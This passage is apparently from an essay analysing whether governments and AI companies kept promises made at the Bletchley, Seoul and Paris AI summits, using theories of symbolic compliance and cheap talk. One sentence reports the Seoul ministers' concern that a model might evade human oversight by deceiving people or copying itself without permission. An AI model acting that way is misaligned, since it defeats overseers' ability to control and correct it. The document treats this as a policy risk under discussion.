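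It is hard to tell whether a forum is weak by design or through compromise. If half of the governments want a treaty and the other half want nothing, a weak forum may just be their compromise. The best evidence of design would be that somebody proposed real powers and others removed them. For the AI summits, that evidence would have to come from drafts and negotiators' accounts, because the final text would look the same either way.

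### Offices, policies and results

Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible signs of obeying a norm without changing the conduct the norm covers. The classic study is Lauren Edelman's 1992 article on American employers and civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* notes that the Act did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant.

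Edelman surveyed 346 organizations and traced when they set up equal-opportunity offices and adopted rules against discrimination. An office was easy for regulators and employees to see, and it left managers much freedom in hiring. Edelman expected this kind of response when a law is ambiguous, concerns procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. The summit declarations are not laws, but they have all three features to a greater degree than the Civil Rights Act.

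A symbolic office can still do some good, because the person running it may take the job seriously. To judge whether that happened, we would need to know who was hired as well as when the office was created. The reasons people give for an office can also change while the office stays. Dobbin and Sutton studied 279 organizations and found that new employment laws prompted them to create antidiscrimination, safety and other departments. Middle managers later stopped connecting these departments with the law and defended them in purely economic terms.

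Edelman's later book adds that courts take an employer's antidiscrimination policy and training program as evidence that it treats people fairly, without examining whether either works (summary by University of Chicago Press, 2016). Having the policy and program then starts to replace the norm of treating people fairly. Something similar would happen with AI if parliaments and journalists treated the existence of a safety institute as proof that a government had kept its promise to cooperate on safety.

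*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes ordinary decoupling, which it calls policy–practice decoupling, from means–ends decoupling, where an organization follows its policy but the policy doesn't serve its goal. Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling has become more common because outsiders now monitor organizations more closely. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) gives the example of the UK police service, which adopted part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts.

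*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes a development charity working in South-East Asia whose British head office introduced a count of "beneficiaries" to reassure donors. The Asian office moved from advocacy and small experimental projects, which produced few countable beneficiaries, to repeating projects that produced many. It built more toilets, but there was hardly any evidence that people's health improved. The director for Asia said that the staff saw this as a failure, although it was a success "in the books".

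The distinction affects both blame and remedy. A government that promised to test frontier models and didn't would be a candidate for organized hypocrisy, but one that tested every model with tests that missed the dangerous capabilities would not. Closer monitoring would help in the first case, but it might make the tests in the second even worse, because officials would concentrate on whatever the monitors counted.

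Ramoglou and colleagues also question the assumption behind most of this research that people who issue a policy want others to follow it. They argue that policymakers often expect only ceremonial adoption and rely on everyone to understand this without being told. Problems arise when somebody takes the words literally. Ramoglou and colleagues restrict the argument to accounting and auditing practices and exclude ethical commitments, so it may not extend to promises about AI safety. If it does, diplomats who signed at Bletchley might not have deceived their colleagues, but they could still have misled members of the public who don't know the conventions.

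### When a costless promise carries information

In economics, cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and does not bind them. The term is less dismissive than it sounds, because listeners can sometimes learn a great deal from such statements. What they learn depends on whether the speaker would benefit from misleading them.

Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose whether to race on frontier AI or hold back by testing new models thoroughly before release. Everybody knows that B is cautious, but only A knows whether A is cautious or competitive. The payoffs below are invented, and each government prefers higher numbers.

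| Outcome for a government | If it is cautious | If it is competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races and the other holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

A cautious government does best by copying the other one, while a competitive government does better by racing, whatever the other one does. If B is cautious, it has to guess what A will do. If p is the probability that A holds back, B can expect a payoff of 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Holding back is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds.

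Suppose B thinks there is a one-half chance that A is cautious and a one-half chance that it is competitive. The chance that A is cautious is too low for B to hold back, so B races. A then races too, whichever type it is, and they each get 2. If A is cautious, they could each have had 4.

Suppose A announces that it will hold back, and the announcement itself doesn't change its payoffs. A cautious A would say this because it gets 4 instead of 2 if B believes it, and a competitive A would say it too because it gets 5 instead of 2. Since both types would say the same thing, B learns nothing from the announcement and races anyway.

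The same kind of announcement is informative when the two governments want the same thing. Suppose they plan to test models jointly and must pick one of two methods. Each gets 4 if they pick the same method and 0 if they don't. If A announces that it will use the first method, B can believe it, because A would only hurt itself by lying. More generally, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a 1982 article that costless messages can carry more information the closer the two sides' interests are. So the same declaration can be informative about shared terminology or testing methods but not about restraint.

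Reputation changes the payoffs of the race. Suppose A loses c points if it promises to hold back and then races. If a competitive A expects B to hold back, it now gets 4 from holding back and 5 − c from racing, so it keeps its word if c is greater than 1. The promise is then credible because it is no longer cheap talk. Anything that reduces the reputational penalty for breaking a promise therefore also makes the promise less believable.

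Empty words should not protect a government from criticism if its critics know that competitive governments sign as readily as cautious ones, because a signature then shouldn't change their opinion of any government. Counter-coupling seems to need an audience that reads too much into the signature or is satisfied by a gesture. Such audiences surely exist, but somebody has to identify them. A government might also sign only to avoid standing out, since refusing can look bad when nearly everyone else has agreed.

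Summits cost hosts money and take up ministers' time, but sincere and insincere governments spend about the same, so the expense doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Unlike organized hypocrisy, cheap talk can also be true. The cautious government's promise to hold back is cheap talk, but the government would have kept it if B had believed it.

### Predictions for a summit series

None of these scholars made predictions about AI summits, so the table below is extrapolated from their theories. The bottom row gives the rival view, that the declarations were a sincere first step towards stronger rules.

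| Notion | Who signs | How specific the text is | What happens to deadlines | How governments react when others quote the text | If the original purpose lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized hypocrisy | Governments under conflicting pressures, including the leading AI powers | Definite enough to satisfy people who want restraint | Governments miss them but repeat the promise | They cite their signature in their own defence | Meetings go on while the pressure for restraint lasts |
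| Ritual cooperation | Almost everybody | Familiar phrases from earlier texts | Governments keep the date of the next meeting and neglect the rest | They point to their attendance | Meetings go on in the same form |
| Empty institution | Opponents of binding rules as well as supporters | Silent on powers, money and enforcement | There are none, or only for more talks | They reply that the text requires nothing | Meetings go on, because they keep the place occupied |
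| Symbolic compliance | Governments that answer to people who care about the norm | Specific about offices and reports, vague about results | Governments set up new bodies on time | They point to the new bodies | Meetings go on while outsiders count them as compliance |
| Cheap talk | Sincere and insincere governments alike | Precise on coordination, vague where interests conflict | Governments drop them when they become inconvenient | They lose little, because nobody relied on the words | Meetings go on only if governments still need to coordinate |
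| Sincere first step | Governments willing to accept obligations later | More specific each time | Governments meet them or explain the delay | They accept the point and adjust | Governments end the series or turn it into something stronger |

Some columns distinguish the rows much better than others. A long list of signatories fits nearly every row, and we'd expect vague wording whenever dozens of governments have to agree, even if most of them are sincere. Deadlines and reactions to criticism should be more revealing, because sincere governments have reasons to handle them differently from the rest.

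### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

The names of the summits offer a first, rough test of the last column. The AI Safety Summit was followed by the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The format stayed much the same, with leaders and ministers meeting in a new host country roughly once a year, but "Safety" disappeared from the title after the first summit.

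The summits look like ritual cooperation, but they fit Merton's version badly. A ritualist in his sense would have kept the word "Safety" and forgotten what it was for. The hosts instead kept holding the meetings and openly announced a different goal, a combination for which Merton has no category. They were also still explaining the purpose of the summits, so by Merton's test the meetings had not become very ritualistic.

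Symbolic compliance is a better explanation. Meyer and Rowan observe that organizations gain support by adopting the labels their audience values, and the managers Dobbin and Sutton studied kept their departments while changing the justification for them. On this account, audiences valued the label "Safety" in 2023, when famous researchers were calling for a pause, and valued it somewhat less by 2025.

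The removal of "Safety" from the summits' name is hard to reconcile with a simple cheap-talk explanation. If the word had no drawbacks and pleased somebody, there was no reason to remove it. Either it no longer pleased anyone important, or it had begun to cause problems, perhaps with companies and governments that associated it with regulation. The change is also hard to reconcile with organized hypocrisy, since a government that wanted cover for racing to develop AI would have had a reason to keep the word.

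The names may also have changed for innocent reasons. A different country chose each one, and hosts like to make a summit their own. India and many of the governments that joined later have few frontier developers, and they had good reasons to care more about access to AI and its benefits than about testing the largest models. In that case the summits' purpose widened more than it lapsed. Some of the original work also continued under the new names. The team of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio published a full report on AI safety shortly before the Paris summit and another shortly before the one in New Delhi. Four titles are weak evidence, and what the signatories agreed to should count for more.

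## What the governments promised in the three texts

Most sentences in the summit declarations state values or describe risks, which makes them talk in Brunsson's sense. A smaller number are decisions, in which the governments promise to do something. The decisions matter more here because a government can break a promise outright, while stating a value only gives it something to fall short of and describing a risk doesn't commit it to act.

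### Sorting the clauses

The talk in the Bletchley Declaration is fairly frank. The signatories admit that they do not fully understand what frontier models can do, and say they are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The decisions are weaker. The governments "resolve" to work together through existing international bodies, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support a network of safety research, and keep up a global dialogue. On frontier risks they would "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to judge when to act. The only date they set was for another meeting, in 2024.

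In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders support existing efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. In the annex, they state a "shared ambition" to connect key partners in an international network. They also list steps that this work "may include", such as sharing information about the capabilities and risks of models.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the most specific of the texts. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to share testing data and to collaborate on testing guidelines. They also recognized a "role" in establishing frameworks for managing risk in their own countries, but did not say they would establish any.

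In the version that the Australian Department of Industry reproduces, the ministers use their most solemn verb for promoting AI. They call themselves "committed" to something four times, always under the headings of innovation or inclusivity. The commitments are to easier access to AI resources for small companies and others, more such resources for researchers, AI education, and "supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies". Under the heading of safety, the ministers "recognize", "acknowledge" and "plan". The difference may matter less than it seems, since different people may have drafted the different parts, and a plan with a date can require more of a government than a commitment to education.

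Most of the concrete items in the Paris Statement had already happened, so listing them committed the governments to very little that was new. According to the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published, founding members had launched the platform for public-interest AI, and participants had discussed AI's energy use. The participants also reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both of which came from an agreement that the UN General Assembly had already adopted.

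| Undertaking | Text | Who was to act | By when | What would show it was done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet again | Bletchley | All signatories | 2024 | A second summit |
| Build risk-based policies on frontier AI | Bletchley | Each country separately | No date | New rules or testing capacity |
| Support a network of research on frontier AI safety | Bletchley | All signatories | No date | Shared or joint research |
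| Create or expand safety institutes and connect them | Seoul Declaration and annex | Ten countries and the EU | No date | Working institutes that exchange results |
| Share testing data and write testing guidelines | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Safety institutes or similar bodies | No date | Shared datasets and published guidelines |
| Advance shared scientific reports on AI risk | Seoul Ministerial Statement | All signatories | First full report expected before Paris | Publication |
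| Identify thresholds of severe risk | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Governments, with companies, civil society and academics | Proposals intended before Paris | Written proposals |
| Improve access to AI resources | Seoul Ministerial Statement | All signatories | No date | Funding or computing time for small users |
| Start a global dialogue and a scientific panel | Paris | Governments through the UN | No date | A first meeting and appointed experts |
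| Continue work on information integrity and AI transparency | Paris | All signatories | No date | Hard to say |

Governments kept two of the three promises that had dates. They met in Seoul in May 2024, and Bengio's team finished its scientific report before the Paris summit. Updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) followed, and then a second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This was an achievement, but the theory of cheap talk would have predicted it, because every government benefits from knowing more about the risks and a report doesn't stop anyone from building anything.

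The promises without deadlines are harder to judge. At Bletchley the governments agreed to build "respective" policies while recognizing that their approaches might differ. Both a strict licensing law and a page of voluntary guidance would meet that description.

### No promise to slow down

The signatories can be defended on the grounds that they never promised restraint, so racing to develop AI did not break their word. At Bletchley they agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement they treated financial investment and research as part of a government's role. In Paris they listed making AI innovation thrive among their priorities. A government that subsidized its AI companies after signing was arguably doing what it had said it would.

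Governments did not undertake in any of the texts to limit computing power, delay a model or let a rival go first. The Future of Life Institute had publicly asked for a moratorium seven months before Bletchley, so the omission was hardly an oversight. The defence that governments never promised restraint is therefore correct on a literal reading.

Scholars of hypocrisy look beyond literal promises, though. Krasner's rulers violate norms, which need not be promises with deadlines. Lipson judged the nuclear powers against the goal of disarmament, even though Article VI strictly requires only negotiations. A critic of the summits could likewise ask which norms the governments appealed to. At Bletchley they wrote that many AI risks are international and therefore "best addressed through international cooperation". They also gave "the acceleration of investment in technology" as part of the reason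 it was urgent to understand the risks, which is awkward for a government that then added to the acceleration. At Seoul the ministers called it "imperative" to guard against the full range of AI risks.

This reply is only partly convincing. Article VI names disarmament as a goal, but the governments at the AI summits never named slower development as one. A critic who accuses them of betraying the spirit of Bletchley may be thinking of the open letter instead. The reply can also make the charge of hypocrisy too broad. If praising cooperation and then pursuing the national interest were enough, nearly every government would be guilty of hypocrisy on nearly every subject.

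One way to tell whether a government's conduct contradicts a declaration is to imagine a minister announcing that conduct at the summit. If a minister at Bletchley had said that their country would spend billions on AI chips, other delegations might have worried, but they could not have pointed to a sentence that the spending contradicted. If the minister had instead said that their country considered catastrophic risk from AI a fantasy, the others would reasonably have asked why it was signing.

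Something close to the second case occurred before the Paris summit. Transformer's *Leaked*, a news article about the draft Paris Statement, reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit's organization for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". At Bletchley, France had signed a text that recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". One official's remark is weak evidence about a government, and it contradicts the earlier text only in words, not in action. But an argument from norms can establish this sort of inconsistency. The argument could also cover a government that weakened safety testing to help its companies win. It does not cover subsidies or data centres as such, so calling those hypocritical requires evidence that they undermined safety or cooperation.

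### Thresholds of severe risk

The plan to identify thresholds is the best test in any of the declarations of whether governments kept their promises, because it called for a specific product by a deadline. A threshold is a point, set in advance, beyond which a model needs extra precautions. For example, governments might agree that a model crosses a threshold when it can guide a person without scientific training through making a known biological weapon.

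The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society bodies and academics to identify the points at which the risks from frontier models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. They promised only to work towards proposals, not to adopt any threshold or stop a model that crossed one.

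The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the Seoul summit, opened by suggesting much more than the ministers had signed. It announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and only later mentioned an ambition to develop proposals. Even critics dropped the qualification. Transformer reported that governments had agreed to "identify thresholds", without saying that they only planned to collaborate on this. The difference between the announcement and the text matters for a theory about reputation because few members of the public read the text.

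The press release also quotes Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, as saying that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would collaborate to set thresholds "where risks become severe". Governments therefore had a separate task, which they could not claim to have finished just because companies had set their own thresholds.

Much of the visible work took place at the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. It opened a public consultation in August 2024. Its *Seeking your views* asked, among other things, whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate and what requirements should apply to systems above them.

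An expert survey followed in September and October. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covered 98 statements, and 166 of the 379 invited experts took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and public authorities could enforce. But they disagreed about the role of computing power used in training, how to justify a particular threshold, and how many levels there should be. Some doubted that thresholds suited AI at all. The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that they were.

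The researchers presented preliminary results to an expert group in November, according to the OECD (2025), but did not publish the full paper until August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session near Paris on thresholds. The OECD's announcement, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, mentions the ambition ministers stated in Seoul. The speakers included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear safety field.

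The discussion was serious and useful preparation for a government proposal, but it was not itself a proposal. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the discussion, describes American aviation regulators' rule that the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants thought it would be difficult to set such a number for AI, because models keep changing and there is little data on past accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The account ends with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

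A larger intergovernmental group also met before the summit. According to Asians in Tech's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, which reproduces a statement by the group's French and Indian co-chairs, 29 states worked for seven months with companies, civil society bodies and international organizations. The group's subjects included safety frameworks, but the co-chairs described its purpose as finding points of consensus and mapping the "fields and needs" of AI governance. They did not describe choosing thresholds as part of that purpose.

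In the Paris Statement, governments did not mention thresholds. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Thresholds were already missing from a draft dated 30 January that Transformer had obtained. After the summit, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the final text was identical to that draft. If so, the experts who met on 7 February discussed thresholds after the declaration had been written, and their discussion did not change it.

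At least 21 of the 27 countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement also signed the Paris Statement, as did the EU. These signatories had set themselves a goal for the Paris summit, but the text they signed there neither reported on the goal nor set a new date. The United States and the UK are among the six countries missing from the Canadian list of signatories, so they bear less responsibility for this omission. Transformer quotes the British government's complaint that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. That objection would have been more persuasive if the UK had also made a proposal on thresholds.

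The governments had less than nine months, and the survey suggests that experts would not have agreed on a common set of thresholds. This is a good excuse for not agreeing on thresholds, but a much weaker one for not proposing any. The ministers could have published several competing options, or a short statement that they needed more time. Companies with a similar deadline did publish their own thresholds, although it is easier for a company to set limits for itself than for 27 countries to agree on limits for everyone.

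Changes of government in London and Washington explain some of the lapse. But the British institute kept working on thresholds under the new government, and the changes can hardly explain why the governments that signed in Paris were silent.

The governments let the plan lapse without comment. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcome the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. A government might well have agreed with them by 2025, but it could have said that it had changed its mind.

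The threshold plan does not fit organized hypocrisy well, because the governments missed the deadline and then didn't repeat the promise. The promise looks more like cheap talk. Ritual cooperation also describes the declarations reasonably well, since the governments end the Paris Statement by looking forward to several more meetings, in Kigali and elsewhere. The view that the declarations were a sincere first step fits the period from Bletchley to Seoul, when the promises became more specific, but it fits the period from Seoul to Paris poorly. The promise may have been useful to some governments while they still seemed likely to keep it.

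### What the companies promised at Seoul

Companies made the clearest promise of restraint at any of the summits. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the sixteen original signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. They also agreed to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining how they would manage severe risks.

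AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains eight commitments. A company must assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It must set thresholds for intolerable risk, describe how it will keep risks below them, and say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It must keep improving these methods, assign people and money to the work, be open with the public about it, and say whether outsiders help check it.

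The companies kept a lot of discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and they can withhold commercially sensitive information in some circumstances. They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. But under the text, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and no government promised as much about its own policies.

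Governments presented the companies' commitments as partly their own success. A UK Government press release said that the UK and South Korea had "secured" them. In their declaration, the leaders at Seoul only "note" the commitments, after recognizing the "particular responsibility" of organizations that develop frontier AI. Governments could therefore point to a promise of restraint without having made one. If a company breaks the promise, its government has not broken one itself, although a government that took credit for the signing might reasonably be expected to comment.

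Signing required little new work for some companies. Ritchie and colleagues note that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined very late. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, that they had signed.

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the resulting frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Soon after the summit, the list included frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies, although xAI's was only a draft.

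| Result | Companies that signed in May 2024 | Companies that joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework or draft | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks from frontier models | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

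The deadline seems to have had some effect. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies announced more than half of their frameworks in 2025, and METR's early list suggests that they did so in the first weeks of the year. Most of the companies that promised a specific product by a set date delivered it, though they faced no legal penalty for failing to. The ministers' plan for thresholds had the same deadline, but no particular minister was responsible for it.

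Transformer complained that President Macron had turned the Paris summit into a showcase for the French tech industry, with constant promotion of the French company Mistral. Mistral had committed to publish a framework by that summit but, according to METR's list, had not done so. France broke no promise of its own by celebrating the company, but a host that cared about the commitments could easily have used the occasion to ask about them.

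The number of frameworks hasn't grown much since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 version) still counted twelve, and a later copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same six companies as having no framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese ones. The eight also include IBM and Samsung, which seems fair, since neither company's document covers severe risks from frontier models.

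The companies promised more than publishing a framework. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR's categories don't match the commitments exactly, but by this rough measure fewer than a third of the signatories have put the central promise fully into their frameworks.

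Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many of them drawn from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they consider natural for such a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company can thus meet the requirement to publish while making the requirement to stop almost impossible to enforce. This comes close to symbolic compliance, at least for the weakest frameworks.

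In 2026 companies signed new voluntary pledges. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House in September on independent audits and stronger internal controls. In December LaCasse described, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, ten principles on responsible development whose signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Every company named in either report had already published a framework under the Seoul commitments. California law also now requires large frontier developers to publish one. The new promises have thus come mostly from companies that had kept at least the easiest part of the Seoul commitments, and there is little sign of new pressure on the companies that had not.

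## What the same governments did about frontier AI

A government's actions on AI can match a summit declaration, contradict it, or be unrelated to it, as building a data centre is. We can easily sort most actions by again imagining a minister announcing them at the summit, but a few fit more than one category.

| Government | Action | Date | Relation to the declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Reporting duty for the largest training runs; safety institute | October and November 2023; duty revoked January 2025 | Matches |
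| United States | Controls on chip exports to China | October 2022 onwards | Unrelated, though in tension with the language of cooperation |
| United States | AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Matches on testing, runs against on cooperation |
| United States | Early government access to top models; forced withdrawal of two models | June 2026 | Matches on risk, runs against on cooperation |
| United Kingdom | £100 million safety institute | November 2023 | Matches |
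| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025 | Unrelated |
| United Kingdom | No law on the most powerful models, despite a pledge | July 2024 onwards | Unrelated, but runs against the governing party's manifesto |
| EU | AI Act, with duties for the largest models | In force August 2024 | Matches |
| France | Lobbying to weaken those duties | Before March 2024 | Runs against |
| France | €109 billion of investment in AI | February 2025 | Unrelated to Bletchley, matches Paris |
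| EU | Sixteen-month delay to duties for high-risk uses | 2026 | Mostly unrelated to frontier AI |
| China | Rapid growth in AI investment | 2025 | Unrelated |
| China | World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed July 2025; 29 countries signed in July 2026 | Matches, with a competitive side |
| South Korea | Safety institute; AI Basic Act | November 2024; January 2026 | Matches |
| South Korea | Drive to become a top-three AI power | 2024 onwards | Unrelated |

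### Testing institutes and scientific reports

The safety institutes are the most visible thing governments did that matches their declarations. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions that had one or something similar by October 2024: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Their budgets varied widely. Canada provided C$50 million and the EU €46.5 million to set up its AI Office, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The British institute had £100 million, although sources disagree about whether this was for two years or for the period up to 2030.

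The British, American and Japanese institutes mainly evaluate models, for example by testing whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also do research, work on technical standards and cooperate with each other. None of them has regulatory powers, whereas the EU's AI Office regulates the whole European AI market. The leaders at Seoul had supported creating institutes and connecting them, and the network met in San Francisco that November, so governments kept this promise even though it had no deadline.

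It is less clear whether the declarations caused any of this. The British institute began as a taskforce in April 2023, two months before Sunak announced the summit. Brunsson would call this legitimation, where politicians approve what administrators are already doing. The case for influence is stronger in Japan, which founded its institute three months after Bletchley. Araujo and colleagues say that the British process leading up to the summit heavily influenced all three institutes.

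The institutes could also be symbolic offices of the kind Edelman found among American employers. The best evidence against this is that they do real tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the UK had built an institute that "moves as quickly as a tech startup" and began large-scale tests as soon as it got access to a model. But the institute tests Anthropic's models, and a company has good reason to praise an examiner that cannot stop a release. Ritchie and colleagues report that dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, also urged Congress to keep the American institute, which suggests that they found it useful and not very burdensome.

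The International AI Safety Report is more awkward for the governments that commissioned it. The 2026 edition covers misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control over advanced systems) and damage to society from widespread use. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, cites these categories and calls on Congress to act on frontier risks. If the governments had wanted only a harmless ritual, they would probably not have kept paying scientists to produce material their critics can use.

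In July 2026 governments also delivered the two UN bodies that the Paris signatories had promised. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where a new panel of 40 scientists presented its first report. The panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicize the evidence. Organizers had received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments' priorities differed from those of scientists, companies and campaigners. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

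Almost none of this work requires anybody to slow down, as the theory of cheap talk would predict. The European AI Act is the main exception.

### The United States under Biden and Trump

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs and safety tests for systems more advanced than any that then existed. This binding requirement went further than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. His administration was also competing hard. In October 2022 it had barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips, and its later AI Diffusion Rule would have extended export controls to the weights of some models (the numbers a model learns in training). The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, according to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review.

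I would class the chip controls as unrelated to the Bletchley declaration rather than as contradicting it, though without much confidence. The declaration doesn't mention chips, and China signed it a year after the controls began, knowing that the American government, another signatory, was denying it chips. An American official could add that a wider lead over China would make it easier for American companies to be careful. On the other hand, the signatories wrote that international cooperation was the best way to address many risks, and it is odd to cooperate with a country on a technology while trying to keep that country from developing it.

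President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but some federal interest in AI risk continued. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, the White House describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and proposes to remove regulations, tighten controls on chip-making equipment and press allies to adopt the same controls, with tariffs if necessary. It complains that international bodies have produced "vague 'codes of conduct'" and that Chinese companies have tried to shape those bodies' standards. But it also tells the renamed American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it calls for investment in methods of understanding and controlling AI systems.

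The administration went further after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug". According to Just Security, Trump then withdrew a draft order in May, hours before the signing ceremony, because of worries that it could slow American companies in the race with China.

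Trump signed a different version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

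Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national anywhere. The company shut the models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with American interests. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

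These steps match the declarations much better on action than on cooperation. At Bletchley the signatories resolved to identify risks and "as appropriate act", and taking a model off the market counts as acting. But a ban covering all foreign nationals would on its face have included safety researchers in allied countries. The framework remains secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that nobody outside knows whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

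The Seoul plan called for shared thresholds of severe risk, but the American government is now writing one alone and in secret, for cyber capabilities only. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government's decision in June rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold.

### France invests while the EU regulates

The EU has done more than any other signatory to turn concern about frontier AI into law. Its AI Act placed extra duties on general-purpose models that might pose systemic risk, initially defined as those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models met that definition at the time. Most major AI companies have since agreed to follow a code of practice that explains how to comply. Chatham House points out that the code is voluntary and remains controversial, but the duties it covers are legally binding.

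France took part in this rather reluctantly. Chatham House says that France and Germany, citing concerns about competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. The European Parliament added general-purpose AI to the draft in June 2023, and the EU passed the Act the following March, so France was probably lobbying around the time it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

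President Macron's announcement of €109 billion for AI got much more attention. Olson, a newspaper columnist, described how Macron used the Paris summit to publicize the investment and promote French technology. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) quotes his phrase "a time for innovation and acceleration" as a sign of the wider turn away from safety. But the Paris signatories listed making AI innovation thrive among their aims, so Macron was doing what France had just agreed to do.

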